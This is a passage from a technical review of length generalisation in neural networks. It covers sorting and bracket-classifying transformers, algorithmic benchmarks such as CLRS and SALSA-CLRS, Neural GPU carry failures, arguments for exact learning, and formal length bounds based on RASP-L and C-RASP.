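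Single-stage networks fail on lists of consecutive numbers even when the lists are short. Their failure on long lists is therefore partly a failure to generalise to different structures, which an experimenter could have found by testing only short lists.

Training on longer lists, which are more crowded, reduced the problem. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 scored 89% on 32 consecutive numbers, and those trained on lists of 64 scored 100% on 64. Two-stage networks trained on lists of 32 also scored 100% on 32 consecutive numbers, although such a list would almost never appear in their training data.

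In the two-stage networks, each layer's role seems to depend on the gap between the current number and the next. In most of them, the first layer's attention was enough when the next number was exactly one larger, and the second layer's attention became essential as the gap grew. At medium gaps, the first layer may also set a rough upper limit for the second layer's search. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number, the second layer's attention usually went to a number between the current one and the chosen one.

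However, networks can generalise without using both layers. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads, single-stage networks generalised too, as did networks with only one layer. The link between the number of stages and success on longer lists therefore depends on the architecture.

Which networks do better on longer lists also depends on the task. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the smallest of 16 numbers, drawn from 1 to 4,096 with repeats allowed. Some networks again needed the second attention layer and some did not, but this time the single-stage networks did better on longer lists. The two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow.

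The single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest a reason. Attention is proportional to eᵃ, where a is the score that the network gives to a number. If the minimum has score a₁ and each of n copies of the next smallest number has score a₂, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only when

a₁ − a₂ > log n.

Each extra copy increases the difference in scores required. In both tasks, the networks that generalised were those whose weak points stayed rare in longer lists. A preference for simple procedures would not have predicted this, because the simpler procedure did better in one task and worse in the other.

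### What removing a component can show

Removing a component shows whether a network depends on it for the problems tested, but the result may differ on other problems. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets as acceptable or unacceptable. In the training data, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every unacceptable string broke both rules, so a network could learn either rule. The two rules give different results for the string ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

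All the networks scored at least 99% on strings like those in training. On strings where the two rules give different answers, most networks fell into two clusters, one for each rule. Networks in a small third cluster classified these strings by their first bracket. They did not use this method on strings like those in training, where it would have failed.

Li and colleagues then disabled the learned attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on the separating strings changed substantially. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. An experimenter who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

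One type of attention head was common in networks that followed the nesting rule, and its presence helped to predict whether a network would follow it. Yet disabling these heads made the networks follow the rule more often. Finding a component in networks that generalise therefore does not show that it causes generalisation.

The sorting study has better support than a single removal test would give, because Gatmiry and colleagues also found the lists on which single-stage networks fail and redirected attention to see how the output changed. But "two-stage" describes which parts a network needs and does not fully specify its procedure. A minority of two-stage networks needed the second attention layer even for gaps of 1, so they must have divided the computation differently from the others.

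### Attention patterns in language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues imitated separate runs. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and continued training. With 10% multiple-choice questions in the training data, the 80 versions of the smaller model formed two clusters. One scored near 0% because its models did not answer in the required form, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The versions of the larger model all scored around 25% or above. Language models can therefore also split into clusters, but these clusters differed mainly in the form of their answers.

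Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied complete training runs of Pythia, a family of language models with published copies from many points in training. They examined ten runs, each with a different random seed, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model saw the digits 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 and had to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned it, but at different times, with larger models learning earlier on average.

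The probability of the correct digit jumped between one checkpoint and the next. At the same time, some attention heads shifted from attending almost evenly across tokens to attending to specific ones, such as the previous token or the one to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. Because the other weights stayed the same, this is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

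Experiments on artificial tasks support this explanation. In one, the network had to predict each cell in a row from three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, no network made progress in 10,000 training steps. When the experimenters pushed attention towards the relevant cells, the networks began learning almost at once.

Baherwani and colleagues note that their language models were small and their tasks simple. They also used a single prompt per task for most of their analysis, and the same model could learn different prompts for one task at different times.

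Their explanation covers only some of the differences between runs. A model that has not yet learned to copy makes errors on its training data, so further training may correct them. The addition and sorting runs that failed already had almost no training loss, so there was little training signal to move them towards a procedure that works on longer problems.

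## What an average over steps, problems and inputs hides

A network can get 99.9% of its steps right and still get most long answers wrong. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n steps are right is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
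| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

To get 95% of 1,000-step answers right, a network would need an accuracy of about 99.995% per step.

### When step errors are not independent

If errors at different steps are not independent, the average accuracy per step is a poor guide to how many whole answers are right. Suppose 0.1% of all steps are wrong and every answer has 1,000 steps. The share of right answers could be as low as 0%, if each answer contains exactly one error, or as high as 99.9%, if all the errors fall in answers where every step is wrong.

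Errors concentrate when some problems are harder than others. If a network makes no mistakes on half of the problems and gets 0.2% of steps wrong on the other half, its average step accuracy is still 99.9%, but it gets about 57% of 1,000-step answers right, instead of the 37% it would get if errors were spread evenly over all problems. A network may also correct an earlier mistake and still reach the right final answer.

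The formula that always holds is

P(all n steps right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where pₜ is the probability that step t is right given that all the earlier ones were. The simple formula assumes that every pₜ is the same. If accuracy falls late in a computation, a test that stops before then will give far too high an estimate for longer ones.

### The CLRS and SALSA-CLRS tests

Much of the evidence on long computations comes from networks that learn to carry out textbook algorithms. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) uses 30 algorithms from a standard textbook, covering sorting, searching, graphs, strings and geometry. It represents every problem as a graph, a set of nodes with connections between them. Networks train on problems with at most 16 items, and the standard test uses problems with 64. The training data can include hints,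 the algorithm's intermediate states.

Providing hints does not ensure that a network follows the algorithm. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) found in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* that the benchmark's basic network learned the hints for insertion sort only weakly. They could often read the sorted list from the network's internal state before the algorithm would have finished.

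CLRS lets every node exchange information with every other, so memory use grows too quickly for tests on very large graphs. Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023), in *SALSA-CLRS*, kept only the connections in the graph itself and limited the benchmark to six algorithms that work this way. Networks train on graphs with up to 16 nodes and face test graphs with up to 1,600. There are 15 test sets, one for each combination of five sizes and three types of graph:

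- **Erdős–Rényi graphs**, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a connection. The training graphs are all of this type.
- **Watts–Strogatz graphs**, which start as a ring of nodes connected to their near neighbours and then have some connections moved at random.
- **Delaunay graphs**, which join random points on a plane into triangles.

Breadth-first search, one of the six algorithms, starts at a source node and at each step reaches every unreached neighbour of the nodes already reached. It records each node's parent, the neighbour from which the search arrived. At 1,600 nodes, the network RecGNN predicted 99.2% of parents correctly on Erdős–Rényi graphs, 82.1% on Watts–Strogatz graphs and 55.6% on Delaunay graphs. The average of 79% hides both the near-perfect result on the familiar Erdős–Rényi graphs and the poor one on Delaunay graphs.

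A model can predict the correct parent for 99% of nodes and still make a mistake in almost every graph. The table gives Minder and colleagues' results for breadth-first search on Erdős–Rényi graphs with 800 nodes, averaged over five runs. The last column is the share of correct nodes raised to the power 800.

| Network | Nodes right (%) | Whole graphs right (%) | Whole graphs right if errors were independent (%) |
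|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 98.0 | 2.2 | 0.00001 |
| PGN | 99.0 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| RecGNN | 99.3 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

All three networks solved more whole graphs than they would have if their errors were independent, so the errors must be concentrated in certain graphs or runs. PGN is more accurate than GIN on individual nodes but solves fewer whole graphs, so the choice of measure can change which network looks better.

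### An average over 30 tasks

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, November 2026) reports an average of 97.04% on CLRS with a separate network for each task and 97.20% with one network for all 30 tasks, in both cases training without hints. The best earlier result was 96.64%, from *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026).

FloydNet averaged 96.64% over 30 tasks, but its scores were very uneven. It scored at least 99% on 19 tasks, and three of the other 11 account for half of the total shortfall from 100%. Those three are finding the part of a list with the largest sum (86.2%), building an optimal search tree (82.9%), and quickselect (80.3%), which finds an item of a given rank in an unsorted list. The quickselect score had a standard deviation of 8 points over three runs.

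The average also mixes 10 scores from networks trained with hints and 20 from networks trained without them. On depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before turning back, FloydNet scored 100% with hints and 75.1% without them. This gap barely shows in the overall average, which would fall by less than two points if every score came from a network trained without hints.

The average also doesn't show what happens beyond 64 items. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with 160 nodes, FloydNet trained without hints predicted every parent correctly in breadth-first search but only 60.6% in depth-first search.

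Mohsenvand found a cause of such errors in one type of network, which passes a list of real numbers from each step to the next. In depth-first search on the standard test, three runs identified 96.6%, 76.0% and 87.6% of parents correctly. At depths seen in training, the correct parent's score exceeded the highest wrong score by about 15. Deeper in the search, this margin shrank to between −0.6 and 4.4, and a negative margin means a wrong answer. The network's accuracy therefore depended on search depth. A version that rebuilt its state at every step from yes-or-no comparisons was correct on every test graph with 64, 96 or 128 nodes.

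### A search that finishes too early

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) show in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* that a network can reproduce every intermediate step in its training data and still fail later. They trained a network with about 200,000 parameters on the breadth-first search task from SALSA-CLRS, using 23 seeds. The network applies the same computation at every step. For each node, it receives the nodes reached so far, the node's number of neighbours, and a hidden state of 128 numbers carried over from the previous step. It then outputs which nodes to mark as reached.

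The 6,000 training graphs had between 4 and 16 nodes. The search took at most five steps in 99% of them and never took more than eight. For testing, the experimenters added loop-free mazes and chains of cliques, which are groups of nodes that are all connected to each other. Each clique had 16 nodes, and two random connections joined it to the next one. The table gives averages over the 23 runs.

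| Test graphs | Neighbours per node | Steps to the farthest node | Whole graphs right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, 1,024 nodes | 2 | 403 | 100 |
| Delaunay, 800 nodes | 7 | 17 | 100 |
| Chains of 64 cliques, 1,024 nodes | 15 | 77 | 74.8 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 800 nodes | 15 | 4 | 22.6 |

No run was close to the 74.8% average on chains. Seventeen runs solved every chain of 32 or 64 cliques, while the other six solved only about 3% of the longer chains on average. These six searched correctly for a while, then marked nodes as reached before the search got to them. On one chain, a network made its first errors at step 16 and had marked every node by step 17. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood. Yet all six reproduced every step of all 6,000 training graphs, and all 23 networks solved the mazes.

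The main cause was the number of neighbours, which the network receives divided by eight. In training, this input averaged 0.62 and was above 1.38 for only 1% of nodes. In the chains, it was at least 1.88, which was the highest value seen in training. The experimenters then tested one of the six networks by giving every node the same value for this input. The network flooded after 48 steps at 1.6, 16 at 1.9, 4 at 2.5 and 2 at 3.0.

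A high value seems to push the hidden state a little closer at each step to the point where the network marks the node as reached. In the mazes, the value is too low for this to happen. In the training graphs, high values were rare and the searches ended within a few steps, so the flood did not have time to appear. Large Erdős–Rényi graphs are shallow, but some of their nodes have even more neighbours than those in the chains, and accuracy fell on these graphs too.

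Two changes to how the trained networks were run support this explanation. When the experimenters fixed the input at 1.0 during testing, all 23 networks solved every graph in all 21 test sets. Clearing the hidden state every four steps repaired five of the six networks that had flooded. Neither change altered the weights, so these results are better evidence of the cause than a comparison with newly trained networks would be.

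The hidden state might instead have counted steps and triggered the flood after a set number of them. To test this, the experimenters used a typical input for the first k steps and then restored the true one. If the state drifted, the flood should come k steps later, but if it counted steps, the flood should not be delayed unless k is at least the number of steps the flood normally takes to begin. None of the six networks met the criterion for counting. Three behaved as expected under drift and three fell between the two predictions, so drift may not be the full explanation.

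### How far the search stays exact

The share of correct parents is a poor measure of when a search goes wrong. In the mazes, always choosing the neighbour with the lowest number gives the right parent about 54% of the time without any search. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi therefore also measure the exact-timing radius. Let a(k) be the share of nodes k steps from the source that the network first marks as reached at step k, over all graphs in a test set. The radius is the largest d for which

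a(k) ≥ 0.95 for every k from 0 to d.

The radius is the distance up to which a network gets at least 95% of the nodes at each distance right. If a network is correct up to step 16 but marks all the remaining nodes at that step, its radius is 16, whether the graph is 20 or 100 steps deep. On one sample of Erdős–Rényi graphs with 800 nodes, the networks named 65% of parents correctly on average, but their average radius was 1.4 steps. Since the radius allows some errors, it does not replace the share of whole graphs solved.

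No SALSA-CLRS test set is both deep and dense, so the benchmark could not have revealed the failure on chains. The SALSA-CLRS networks can also flood. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained them with the benchmark's code and examined only runs that had learned the small graphs. On the longest chains, 3 of 7 GIN runs, 1 of 10 PGN runs and none of the 8 RecGNN runs flooded. These networks do not receive the number of neighbours as an input, and they flooded at nearly the same step on mazes as on chains, so the cause must be different. One GIN run also flooded on 199 of the 200 largest Delaunay graphs tested, always at step 18 or 19.

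### Comparing two ways of training

Training normally adjusts each step partly according to how its hidden state affects errors at later steps. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also cut this link, so that each step learned only from its own errors. All 23 runs then solved the deep chains, compared with 17 of 23 under ordinary training.

Both methods used the same seeds. Their outcomes differed on six seeds, and the new method did better on all six. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, the probability that chance alone would produce so uneven a split. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the test was one of several comparisons. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and never lets a corrected value be lower than the one before it. It raises the p-value here to 0.16, which is above the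 threshold.

The comparison is only weak evidence that the new method prevents floods. With six failures under ordinary training, the p-value could not have been below 0.031 even if the new method had worked perfectly. With the same fivefold correction, a clear result would have needed at least eight failures under ordinary training and none under the new method.

Other experiments suggest that any protection is limited. The experimenters examined three networks trained with the new method, and these also flooded when the neighbour input was raised to 2.2 or more. In another design, the network added up neighbours' states instead of averaging them and was not given the number of neighbours. With that design, 10 of 23 runs failed under the new method and 15 of 23 under the ordinary one.

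### Inputs that random tests almost never contain

Random tests can also miss failures on small, simple problems. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) studies a network that applies the same layers more times to longer inputs. After careful training, some of these networks got over 99% of random 100-digit multiplications exactly right. Yet such a network could multiply 2 by 2 correctly and fail when each 2 had 99 leading zeros. One network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits.

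If all digits are equally likely in every place, a random 100-digit number starts with ten zeros only once in 10 billion tries, and with 99 zeros once in 10⁹⁹.

Long carries are rare for a similar reason. In decimal addition, a carry passes through a place and on to the next only if the two digits there add up to 9, as in 4 + 5. This has a probability of 1/10, so a carry passes through k further places with probability 10⁻ᵏ. In binary, the probability is 2⁻ᵏ. Price and colleagues found that most networks trained on decimal addition became unreliable on carries longer than about six digits.

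Only about one in 240,000 random 100-digit additions has a carry that passes through at least seven further places. A network that got every one of these additions wrong could still score 99.9996%. A test would need about 720,000 random additions to have a 95% chance of including at least one such carry.

Using longer random numbers barely tests longer carries, because the longest carry in a random 100-digit addition is on average less than one place longer than in a random 20-digit addition. As with the contradictions of Schlegel and colleagues, the problem gets larger but needs hardly any more reasoning. When Price and colleagues added long carries to their 20-digit training problems, the networks usually handled carries of 20 places but not of 30.

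A decimal addition network was trained with 1,121 different seeds, and the length of carry at which the error rate reached 50% was measured for each. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for 5.5%. The best network reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding a network that could handle 1,000 digits this way would take 200 million attempts.

### How to search for failures

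One way to find such failures is to test inputs that require applying the rule in unusual ways. Price and colleagues tried numbers padded with zeros, highly symmetric numbers, and pairs whose product is 10¹⁰⁰ or 10¹⁰⁰ − 1. The lists of consecutive numbers that some sorting networks failed to sort are another example. Once a weakness is known, the experimenter can increase one property, such as the length of a carry, until the network begins to fail.

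Quantities inside the network can also cause failures. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend comparing the range of every input, and of every sum or average over neighbours, between training and test problems. This comparison would have revealed the problem with the neighbour input before any test on deep graphs, but not the floods in GIN and PGN, which had another cause. They therefore also recommend testing on deep graphs, including dense ones.

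A computer can do some of the search for difficult cases. Mohsenvand tried this on strongly connected components, a task that groups nodes that can all reach one another by following arrows. The method changed small graphs one connection at a time and kept those on which several saved networks gave different answers. Adding these graphs to the training data raised the score from 90.0% to 97.1%, while graphs designed by hand gave 98.2%.

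Comparing networks' answers reveals only the mistakes they do not all share. Neural GPUs trained with different seeds failed on different zero-padded numbers, so a comparison would expose those failures. But they all failed on long carries, and a comparison would miss any wrong answers they had in common.

A network's failures on problems found by searching show that it has not learned the rule, but its failure rate on those problems is not an estimate of how often it will fail in use. To estimate that, an experimenter needs a random sample of the problems users will pose.

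### The argument for correctness on all inputs

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that researchers should aim for exact learning, meaning correctness on every possible input. The idea goes back to work by Dana Angluin in the 1980s. Suppose the loss ℓ(x) is 0 when a network answers problem x correctly and 1 when it does not. Ordinary statistical learning tries to minimise

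the average of ℓ(x) over problems drawn from a distribution,

while exact learning tries to minimise

the largest value of ℓ(x) over all problems.

The second quantity is 1 if the network gets even one problem wrong. It also equals the highest average loss possible under any generator, because a generator could produce only the problem the network gets wrong. A network that works with every possible generator has therefore learned exactly.

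One argument for aiming for error-free reasoning is that a well-specified reasoning problem has a definite set of correct answers, even if nothing like it appears in the training data. In image recognition, by contrast, the examples themselves define what is correct. The developers of a general-purpose system also do not know which problems people will give it, so they cannot choose one distribution of problems and ignore the rest. Formal systems show that error-free deduction is possible, and developers who aimed for it would not have to decide which errors are acceptable.

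György and colleagues use a simple example to show why random data is not enough. A network receives two binary numbers of m digits each and must say whether the first is at least as large as the second. The rules "at least as large" and "larger" give different answers only when the numbers are equal, which has probability q = 2⁻ᵐ. The chance that n random examples include no equal pair is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≥ 1 − nq,

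which is at least one half if n is no more than 1/(2q). Without an equal pair, both rules give identical training data, so any learning method must have at least a 50% chance of choosing wrongly under one of them. Its overall chance of failing under that rule is therefore at least one in four. With 50-digit numbers, this holds for anything up to about 560 trillion examples.

The same calculation applies to testing. A random test of any practical size would not distinguish a network that had learned "larger" from one that had learned "at least as large", but a single problem with two equal numbers would. Training sets can also be small if the examples are chosen carefully. For one standard method of learning rules of this kind from inputs of d binary digits, György and colleagues prove that some set of at most 2d + 2 examples is always enough to teach the rule exactly. For two 50-digit binary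 numbers, that is 202 examples.

They also trained a transformer to write out forward chaining on the SimpleLogic problems of Zhang and colleagues. After training on rules-first problems, it scored 100% on new problems of that kind and 99.9% on labels-first problems. It did far better than the networks that answered directly, but still made some errors on labels-first problems.

### Whether a useful system must be exact

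Exact learning is too strict to be a good measure of progress. It assigns the same loss to a network that is wrong on one problem in a quadrillion as to one that is wrong on all of them, although the difference is enormous for someone using the system. Users care about how often errors occur on the problems they have, how much harm each error does, and whether anyone would notice it. People rely on pocket calculators, for example, even though a calculator cannot add numbers too long for its memory.

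If a program can verify each answer, a system can also use a network that is often wrong without ever accepting a wrong answer. György and colleagues acknowledge this for systems such as AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs in a formal language. When learning only guides the search, its mistakes slow the system down but do not make its results incorrect. They add, however, that many problems are stated in ordinary language, so a learned component must first translate them, and a correct proof of a mistranslated problem does not solve the original. In one system they cite, the translations were correct 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46% on others.

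They also consider the objection that current methods may gradually make systems reliable for nearly all practical purposes. Some of their evidence of unreliability comes from older language models such as GPT-4, and they grant that newer models often succeed where these failed. They reply that even very rare mistakes are unacceptable when one could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to demand extreme reliability in such uses, but it does not show that every useful reasoning system must be exact.

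Another objection is that exactness is hard to confirm. An experimenter who doesn't look inside a network that compares two m-digit binary numbers might have to test it on all 2²ᵐ pairs. György and colleagues accept this but argue that a goal can be worth pursuing even when nobody can verify that a system has reached it.

The case for requiring perfect accuracy is strongest when testing whether a network has learned the governing rule, because even a very rare error on a problem within the network's capacity is then evidence against its having learned the rule.

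### Robust and probabilistic length generalisation

Between exactness and an average over random problems lies a test that adds selected hard cases. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, define two measures for addition and multiplication:

- **Probabilistic length generalisation** is the largest number of digits m for which a model gets ten random problems right, five with numbers of exactly m digits and five with numbers of at most m digits.
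- **Robust length generalisation** also requires it to be right on every pair of m-digit numbers that each repeat a single digit, such as 777 × 444. There are 100 such pairs in decimal and 4 in binary.

The table compares the Neural GPU with the paper's own models, called agents. The Neural GPU was trained on binary numbers of up to 20 digits, and the agents on numbers of up to three digits for addition and five for multiplication.

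| Task | Neural GPU, probabilistic | Neural GPU, robust | Agent, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | at least 2,000 digits | at most 20 | at least 3,850 |
| Binary multiplication | at least 2,000 digits | at most 8 | at least 600 |
| Decimal addition | – | – | at least 2,450 |
| Decimal multiplication | – | – | at least 180 |

The agents made no errors at any length tested, and the tests stopped only when the computer ran out of memory. At each step, an agent reads one square of a grid, writes a symbol there, and stays or moves to a neighbouring square. It learned from records of a correct program's symbols and movements, whereas the Neural GPU had seen only problems and answers. The experimenters also gave each agent a hidden state with as many numbers as the program had internal states. The agents therefore had much more help in finding the rule, so the comparison does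 not show that they would do better with the same data.

The agent correctly added two binary numbers of 3,850 digits in about 30 million steps. If its steps had failed independently, even one error per 10 million steps would have left only a 5% chance of finishing correctly. The success is less surprising if the agent keeps meeting the same few situations and handles each one the same way every time. Its errors would then depend on the situation, and an agent that handled every situation correctly could continue indefinitely.

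Ten correct answers to random problems are compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%. The robust measure adds only one kind of hard case, numbers with repeated digits, which Papazov and colleagues chose because they had found them difficult for their models. They also included shorter numbers of this kind in the training data. The agents' success on repeated digits is therefore good evidence of length generalisation for that kind of problem, but weaker evidence about hard cases nobody had thought of.

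Papazov and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide whether two agents of this type always behave the same way, because such agents can carry out any computation. This does not rule out a proof for a particular network. Mohsenvand trained small networks to work out who is whose ancestor from statements that a language model had read. Each trained network amounts to a finite table, and two finite checks proved that all 23 networks that learned the task are correct for any number of statements. The proofs assume that the language model read every statement correctly and that nobody is their own ancestor.

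## When agreement on short problems guarantees agreement on long ones

A finite number of correct answers can prove that a network has learned the governing rule only with the right assumptions about the network. Suppose the network's behaviour and the governing rule both belong to a known class of rules, and any two different rules in the class disagree on some input of at most N symbols. A network that is correct on every input up to length N is then correct on every longer input too. Whether such an N exists, and how large it is, depends on the class.

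### The length bound N

For a class F of rules that answer "yes" or "no" to strings of symbols, the length bound is

N(F) = the smallest n such that any two different rules in F disagree on some string of length n or less.

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) proves when this bound exists and when a program can calculate it. One of its examples is the class of finite automata with at most c states. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its next state depends only on the symbol and its current state. The final state determines the answer.

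The rule "the string has an even number of 1s" needs two states. Suppose a two-state automaton correctly answers "yes" on the empty string, "yes" on 0 and "no" on 1. Its starting state must then mean "yes" and its other state "no", and we know where each symbol leads from the starting state. We don't know where 0 and 1 lead from the other state, so four rules remain possible, including "the string has no 1s". The automaton's answers on 10 and 11 determine which rule it follows, so N is 2.

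In general, N is at most 2c − 2. To see why, we can pool the states of two automata, at most 2c in total, and group together those that accept the same strings of length k or less. When k is 0, there are at most two groups, "yes" and "no". Raising k by one either splits a group or changes nothing, and once it changes nothing, the groups stay the same for every larger k. There can be at most 2c − 2 splits before every state is in its own group.

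For 20 states, N is therefore at most 38. That is short, but the guarantee as stated requires correct answers on all binary strings of length 38 or less, and there are about 550 billion of them.

If the number of states is unlimited, no length N is large enough for agreement up to N to guarantee agreement on longer strings. For any N, the rule that always answers "no" and the rule that answers "yes" only to a string of N + 1 ones agree on every string up to length N but disagree at length N + 1. A class of rules has such an N exactly when it contains finitely many rules, so a guarantee always needs some limit on how complex the rule can be.

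Even then, the bound may be impossible to calculate. A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that generates strings, such as properly nested brackets. There are finitely many grammars of size c or less, so N exists for every c, but no program can calculate it, or any upper limit on it, from c. Such a program would let us decide whether two grammars generate the same strings, by comparing them on every string up to the calculated length. That problem is undecidable. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a computable bound exists exactly when a program can decide whether any two rules in the class are the same.

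They also show that a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with the data is the best possible in terms of the length of training data it needs. If it is given all strings up to a certain length, and that length keeps increasing, it eventually settles on the right grammar, but nobody can calculate in advance when that will be.

### The RASP-L conjecture

To apply this to transformers, we need a class of rules that fits what they learn. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed one based on RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. RASP-L is a restricted version of it. Programs have no loops or branches, and each line compiles into at most one transformer layer. Their conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalise in length if three conditions hold:

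- a single transformer could solve the task at every length;
- the solution has a short RASP-L program;
- the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it and then fails on longer inputs.

Counting from one number to another meets these conditions. The program finds the two given numbers, looks at the last number written, and either adds one or stops. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of 100. Finding the most frequent item in a list, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols also have short programs, and networks generalised on them. For addition, parity (whether the number of 1s is even) and copying with repeats, the researchers knew of no short program, and networks failed beyond the training lengths. Networks generalised on addition and parity too once the researchers changed the format so that short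 programs existed.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict results. They do not claim that the trained weights implement the program or expect perfect accuracy at unlimited lengths. Another weakness is that they never fully formalised RASP-L, so nobody could prove that a task has no RASP-L program, and failing to find one might only mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

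### C-RASP and limit transformers

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the conjecture into a theorem about an idealised learner. They used C-RASP, a language with exact definitions in which programs mainly count. At each position in a string, a program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". The following program checks whether brackets are properly nested:

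1. D = the number of "(" so far minus the number of ")" so far.
2. B = the number of positions so far at which D was below zero.
3. Answer "yes" if D = 0 and B = 0 at the last position.

For the string "())(", D takes the values 1, 0, −1 and 0. D ends at zero, but B is 1 because a bracket closed before it opened, so the answer is "no". The program has depth two because line 2 counts the positions that meet a condition, and that condition itself depends on counts.

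Some programs also need limited information about positions, either whether a position is, for example, odd or even, or whether two positions are within a fixed distance of each other. The table shows which tasks have a program when this information is allowed.

| Task | C-RASP program exists |
|---|---|
| Are there more 1s than 0s? | yes |
| Are the brackets properly nested? | yes |
| Is the length of the string even? | yes |
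| Copy a string with no repeated symbols | yes |
| Is the number of 1s even? | no |
| Ignoring every "e", is the last symbol "b"? | no |
| Copy any string | no |
| Add two numbers of any length | no |

The proof for copying depends on how much information can pass from the first half of an input to the second. In a C-RASP program, this amount grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because the second half can use only counts from the first. But copying 1,000 random binary digits requires 1,000 bits.

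The theorem concerns limit transformers, which are mathematical objects that are never trained. Each represents one procedure for inputs of every length and uses positions only in the limited ways above. Any C-RASP program can be expressed as a limit transformer. For each length n, the idealised learner considers transformers that accept up to n symbols and are correct on every input of length n/2 or less. It picks one with a nearly minimal penalty, which rises with the number of layers and attention heads, the precision of the numbers, the size of the weights, and attention between distant positions. If a limit transformer can perform the task, there is some N₀ such that for every n above N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n, twice the length it had to fit.

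The reason is similar to the one for finite classes, because the penalty leaves only finitely many procedures to choose from, and each wrong one eventually makes a mistake on an input short enough for the learner to see. But the theorem does not give the value of N₀. For tasks without a program, it proves that the chosen transformers would have to become more complex without limit as n grows, but not that networks must fail.

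Huang and colleagues tested the predictions by training transformers on lengths up to 50 and testing them on lengths up to 150. On all eight algorithmic tasks, the transformers succeeded exactly when a program existed for the task. The researchers also used 17 sets of strings that finite automata can recognise. The transformers generalised on the 13 sets for which the researchers found programs and failed on the four for which they proved that none exist. Older recurrent networks had done well on all 17. However, the researchers tried training settings until one worked well up to length 100, so only the scores from 101 to 150 are independent of that choice.

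*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that transformers can in principle express every task in these experiments. Capacity alone would not have predicted the failures, just as it did not for the BERT networks of Zhang and colleagues. In August 2026, *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* added an efficient procedure for deciding whether a given set of strings recognised by a finite automaton has a C-RASP program. Its experiments also matched the predictions, though each score was an average over the best runs.

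### Bounds for one and two layers

Chen and colleagues calculated N for simple C-RASP programs. Their one-layer programs answer "yes" when

a × (number of 1s) − b × (length) > d,

where a, b and d are whole numbers no larger than T in size. For these, N grows at most as T². For a restricted type of two-layer program that makes K comparisons of this kind in its first layer, it grows at most as T to a power proportional to K.

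These bounds depend on T because rules with larger numbers can be harder to tell apart. For example, the rules "more than half of the symbols are 1s" and "more than 50/99 of the symbols are 1s" disagree only when the share of 1s is above 1/2 but no higher than 50/99. The shortest such string has 99 symbols, 50 of them 1s. Suppose an experimenter wants a network to learn the first rule, but it learns the second. If the training strings have at most 49 symbols, the network will pass every test on strings up to twice that length. It will be wrong on 8% of random strings with 99 symbols and on about a third of those with 10,000.

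Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first such bounds for limit transformers, with one or two layers. Their proof uses a simulation argument. Take two transformers f and g and a long input x. If we can build a short input z on which each behaves almost as it does on x, then

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(z)| + |f(z) − g(z)| + |g(z) − g(x)|.

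The first and last terms are small because z imitates x, and the middle one is small if the transformers agree on short inputs. For example, if the output depends only on the share of each symbol, a string of five symbols with three 1s can stand in for a million symbols with 600,000 1s.

For one layer, the length needed to keep the error on all longer inputs to about ε is at most proportional to the larger of

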